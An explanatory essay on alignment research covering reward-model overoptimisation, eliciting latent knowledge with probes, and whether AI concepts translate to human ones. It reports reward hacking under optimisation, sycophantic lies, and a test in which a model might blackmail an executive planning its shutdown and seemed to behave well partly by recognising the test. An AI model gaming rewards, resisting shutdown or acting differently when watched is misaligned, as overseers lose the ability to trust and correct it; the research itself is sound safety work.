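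Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, one of which is simple noise. If the small model's score is the true score plus an independent random error, picking the highest score partly favours large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as the true score, only half of any gain in the small model's score is real. Such noise makes the true score rise more slowly, but doesn't make it fall.

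The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model will then write longer and longer answers, even when the extra length no longer helps. The small and large models agree on typical answers but disagree on the ones that optimisation reaches, which is similar to the planner's problem.

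In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used the AI model GPT-4 as the judge, and a similar curve fitted the results. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

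### Whether larger models narrow the gap

An optimist can reply that a better model has fewer exceptions to exploit, and Gao and colleagues' results partly support this. As they made the reward model larger, β fell smoothly and the true score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse, as the true score peaked at almost the same point and the gap between the two scores barely changed.

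By their curve, a reward model could keep up with a stronger search by improving fairly slowly. If the number of answers grew from 10,000 to 100 million, β would have to fall by only 31 per cent for the peak to keep pace with the search, assuming α stayed the same. In the plans example, by contrast, the share of misread plans would have to fall 10,000-fold to keep the expected number of mistakes constant. How hard it is to narrow the gap depends on whether a concept's errors are mostly moderate and widespread, or rare but very likely to be selected by an optimiser.

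Gao and colleagues chose the curve using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they compared only two sizes of language model, neither of which could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can. Their setup also leaves out errors in human judgement, because it treats the large reward model's scores as correct.

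Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

This growth is slow: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. In their theoretical model, the amount of optimisation should also grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer who optimises less than this misses some of the benefit, while one who optimises more risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

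The same form of curve fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it still fitted when about a third of the preferences were wrong. These fits describe the shape of the curve and do not show that the larger models were harder to exploit. The theory also assumes that the quality of each possible answer is independent and follows a bell curve, which leaves out rare, extremely attractive mistakes like the one in the plan example.

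Developers can also narrow the gap by stopping partway through optimisation, asking people to rate the new answers and training a fresh reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores. There the true score followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), with its own values of α and β. If these constants stay the same in each round and the distances covered add up to d, dividing the process into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final true score. The new ratings cover the unusual answers that the optimiser has just found, much as adversarial training covers the images that fool a network.

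Repeated rounds of human ratings work only if people can recognise the mistakes they are shown. In the vault example, people would rate a perfect fake as a success, so each new round would reward swapping in the fake again.

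## Which worst-case demands the evidence could relax

When an owner asks an AI whether the diamond is still in the vault, several things must go right, and the worst-case standard requires all of them. Evidence about real networks bears on some much more than others, so the standard is easier to judge in five parts.

1. The AI has a counterpart of the human concept.
2. A simple translation is enough to recover it.
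3. Ordinary training finds that translation, and not a human simulator.
4. The translation still works on unfamiliar inputs.
5. It still works when a planner searches for the actions that look best under it.

Convergence between networks is evidence that a human concept has a counterpart in an AI. It is weaker evidence that the translation between the two is simple, because two networks can hold the same information in very different forms. It gives almost no direct evidence about which readout training will find, or how that readout will behave on strange inputs or when a search looks for inputs that make it fail.

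### Why most proposals need a translation

Developers could ignore all five demands if they could align an AI without translating any concepts, but some alignment researchers argue that hardly any proposal manages this. For example, suppose developers have learned a function that scores states of the world described in human terms. The AI plans over states described in its own ontology, so, like De Blanc's agent, it needs a map between the two descriptions before it can use the function.

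Training on human ratings still relies on a map between human concepts and the AI's, even though nobody writes it down. If people rate videos of what an AI did, the reward model learns to score each video by what the viewers think happened, so the implied translation is the human simulator. Even if better psychology let researchers remove every human error from the ratings, the corrected values would still refer to human concepts, and someone would have to connect them to the AI's.

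One sceptic compared this to worrying about the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all conceivable problems, and which engineers safely ignore. A defender of the argument agreed that the right translation might also appear by default, but replied that engineers have seen learning succeed on many real problems and have no comparable record for translation. The defender was also less sure that the argument covers methods that rely on an AI accepting correction, which may not need a full account of human values. Those methods would still need the AI to share the concept of correction, which Yudkowsky expects to be among the concepts that match worst.

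### Internal states that map to words

The best recent evidence on simple translation comes from inside individual language models. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity h affects the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J, and the lens scores every word in the model's vocabulary as

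softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activity into words, and softmax converts the results to probabilities. The translation from activity to words therefore needs only one extra matrix per layer.

The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to produce its answer. Such swaps often failed. Across countries, months, animals and number words, a swap produced the matching new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team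 doubled the swap's strength.

These word patterns never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activity. That figure does not measure how many of the model's concepts are alien to humans, and the features outside the word patterns mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

Some of what lies outside the word patterns still affects behaviour, though. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the word patterns. The model answered French when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, yet numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked for the line's length or for something that depended on it. A monitor that read only the words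 would have missed the count that controlled the line breaks.

The researchers declined to claim that monitoring these patterns is enough for safety, because a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might run without them, as fluent Spanish does. The lens is also limited to single words or pieces of words, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries. A more basic limit for the question of alien ontologies is that the lens could not identify a concept people lack, since it identifies directions that make the model more likely to produce an existing word.

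This is good evidence that simple translations exist for many human concepts in current models, which learned from human text. The natural-latent theorems alone could not provide this evidence.

### Twenty concepts at once

An instruction to keep patients healthy without deceiving or coercing anyone depends on many concepts. Suppose a safety method needs 20 of them, and each has a 95 per cent chance of having a counterpart in the AI. If the chances are independent, the AI has all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If they are perfectly correlated, so that an AI has all 20 or none, the probability is 0.95. If every possible AI lacked exactly one of the 20, the probability would be zero.

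Convergence suggests that the correlation is positive. Whether convergence comes from the structure of the world or from shared human data, its cause should affect many concepts together. As a rough model, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that conditions favour convergence, in which case the AI has each concept with probability 0.99, and a 10 per cent chance that they do not, in which case the probability is 0.59. The average is still 0.95.

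| How the 20 concepts are related | Chance that the AI has all 20 | The same, after people check five and find them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Common cause, as above | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.95 | 1 |

With a common cause, checking a few concepts also gives evidence about the rest. Under independence, each check only settles the concept checked.

These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of one common cause is generous. Agreement about dogs and cars may come from regularities in photographs, which have little to do with consent or correction. If the correlation holds only within groups of similar concepts, checking the easy ones gives little information about the hard ones. The chance of having all 20 also can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one, so if "coercion" has a 60 per cent chance, the total is at most 60 per cent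 even if the other 19 are certain. Correlation is also a risk for anyone relying on Kulveit's explanation, since a change in training data could remove many shared concepts at once.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested fairly directly whether training finds an honest readout in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob does. In the addition task, for example, the model learns to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52.

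The team then trained linear probes, simple readouts of the activity in one layer, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the hardest test, which resembles the owner's problem with the vault, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones, and a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on his. The best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Without the restriction to easy questions, it recovered 89 per cent. Recovery was also higher in more capable models.

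Probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's wrong output, even though they had done well on Alice's questions. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best score on the training questions. This rule worked on average, but it isn't guaranteed to pick a good layer in a different kind of model.

Two other methods needed almost no labels. They looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, which in principle lets them learn from questions nobody can answer. Each recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. When they learned from all the questions, including the hard ones they were meant to help with, one recovered 15 per cent and the other 36 per cent.

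These results count against the idea that a readout trained on easy cases will always copy a system's errors. They are weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Alice is always right in this experiment. A probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say, like the reporter ARC's breaker proposed, would pass every test. The models had also learned the facts before the team taught them Bob's mistakes, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding the facts from a probe.

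### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Other studies have checked whether a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement works on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) starts with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and moves to negated statements, counting problems and arithmetic, using four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a model with 70 billion parameters. It covers five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lie. In the sycophantic kind, the model abandons its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts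 as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts about cities, early layers | The same kind of fact with "not" added | About 0 |
| Counting problems with two cities | Counting problems with five cities | 0.57 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Statements by a model told to be dishonest | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

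An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In early layers, the probe had apparently learned something that depends on whether a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, it handled both forms well. The counting failure is more worrying. A probe trained directly on the five-city problems scored 0.82, so the information was there, but the probe trained on simpler problems did not find it. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the decline.

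Ying and colleagues found that probes for any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. A single probe trained on everything, including both kinds of lie, also did well across the board. They conclude that some directions in a model track truth very generally, others track it only in one domain, and a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. This helps reconcile earlier results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in different directions and transfer only when they happen to align. If Ying and colleagues are right, such differences do not rule out a general direction that the separate probes missed.

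This gives a vault owner limited help. To find the general direction, Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of the lies that the narrower probes had missed. They could also predict almost perfectly (R² of 0.98) how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain. But that comparison also requires labels for the new domain, and people would label a perfect fake wrongly.

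Greater capability may help with some of these failures. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the direction that separates true from false in plain affirmative sentences moves closer to the general truth direction as models become more capable. Post-training can have the opposite effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after it.

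Mallen, Poulis, Ying and their colleagues all trained new probes for each model, so none of these results shows that a probe trained on one model works on another. They do show similar patterns across models, including similar failures. Llama and Qwen models, which come from different developers, both represented sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods after the further training, so models that converge can share a problem that needs the same repair.

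None of the three teams let a planner search for inputs that a probe would wrongly rate as true. Since a reward model's score becomes misleading under heavy optimisation, a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 would probably be no more reliable as a planner's target.

### Would an automatic translator prove too much?

One argument suggests that no method could meet the whole worst-case demand automatically. It considers a method that uses questions people can answer, such as whether the diamond is in the vault in simple cases, to produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not judge. Developers could then add that case to the training data and run the method again. If the method always found another case, they could in principle repeat this until the reporter answered every case correctly.

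The proponents of the argument find this implausible because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot proposes a plan that would turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog could no longer digest food and would starve. But a mirror-image diamond would be acceptable to its owner. To apply "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly in both cases, a reporter has to take account of why people care about dogs and diamonds. The training data contained only plain factual questions, and the proponents could not see where that information would come from. They hoped to find a proof of impossibility but did not have one.

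Several replies argue that the process would never get that far. Each round might add one more case that the reporter gets right without ever reaching the difficult ones. For instance, a reporter that decides whether essays are about astrology could improve forever by learning, each round, to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. A nearly perfect guarantee would also weaken over many rounds. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 rounds were right would be about 61 per cent. Other replies point out that repeating the process adds no information, so whatever the last reporter gets right must already have followed from the original data.

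Another reply is that a reporter need not settle every case. It could answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and a planner could use only plans that get a clear "yes". The proponents answered that the reporter would then have to detect where its concepts stop applying, which again depends on human values. For example, rotating a dog is harmless and mirroring it is fatal, although both are simple geometric changes.

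Convergence is one possible source of the missing information. If the world allows only a limited list of natural concepts, a few examples may be enough to pick out the right one, as Wentworth argues for children learning words. That would help with "diamond" and "dog", but less with "healthy enough for our purposes", unless human purposes are natural abstractions too. The worst-case argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a universal translator than to doubt translators for particular physical concepts.

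### Findings that would justify relaxing each demand

| Demand | Does convergence bear on it? | What would justify relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has a counterpart | Yes, directly | Models with different data, goals and levels of ability all have the particular concepts a method needs, including ones such as consent and correction |
| The translation is simple | Partly | Readouts of a fixed, small size recover those concepts equally well as models grow |
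| Training finds it | Hardly | Readouts trained on easy cases stay correct where even well-informed people would be wrong, in models rewarded for concealment |
| It holds on new inputs | Only if the concepts also have the same boundaries | Readouts keep their accuracy on kinds of input that an independent team chose after training, or reliably flag the inputs they cannot judge |
| It holds under optimisation | No | As planners search more widely, the chance that they select a misjudged plan stays negligible, even with experts trying to raise it |

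Researchers are closest to relaxing the demand for a counterpart, at least for everyday physical concepts in models that learn from human data. They also have some evidence of simple translations for these concepts. The experiments on honest readouts are encouraging, but they have not distinguished a readout of the truth from a readout of what a well-informed person would believe. To test the difference, researchers could choose a field where they know the answer and train a model on data from people who are all mistaken about it.

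### Checks, and failures that nobody sees

Supporters of the typical-case standard can accept that no demand is guaranteed to be met and rely on checks instead. Mallen and colleagues point out that a readout is useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's own answers, provided it makes mistakes on different questions. They also built a detector using only Alice's easy questions, which measured how unusual the model's activity was on each new question. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. A developer could combine several checks like this, investigate whatever they flag, and improve the system after each mistake. Engineers handle most technology this way, and it doesn't require solving a problem that may have no solution.

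Rare failures are harder to catch this way. If its scores for truthful and untruthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 that wrongly flags 1 per cent of truthful answers catches only half of the untruthful ones. If one answer in 10,000 were untruthful, reviewers would go through about 200 false alarms for each untruthful answer they found. Testing in advance can miss rare failures too. A developer who saw no failures in 30,000 independent tests could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but a system with a rate just under that would still fail about 100 times in a million decisions.

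That calculation assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. In an Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs, so its good record may have depended partly on recognising a test. The example also supports the other side, because checking the model's internal activity exposed the weakness in the behavioural test.

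The disagreement then depends on what happens after a failure. If the owner discovers the fake diamond the next day, the loss is limited and people can improve the readout. If the same plan also gave the system lasting control of the cameras, nobody might ever find out. It seems reasonable to relax a demand where people can see and undo mistakes, and to keep it for irreversible decisions. Someone still has to sort the decisions beforehand. If people leave that to the AI, it also has to share their concept of "irreversible".
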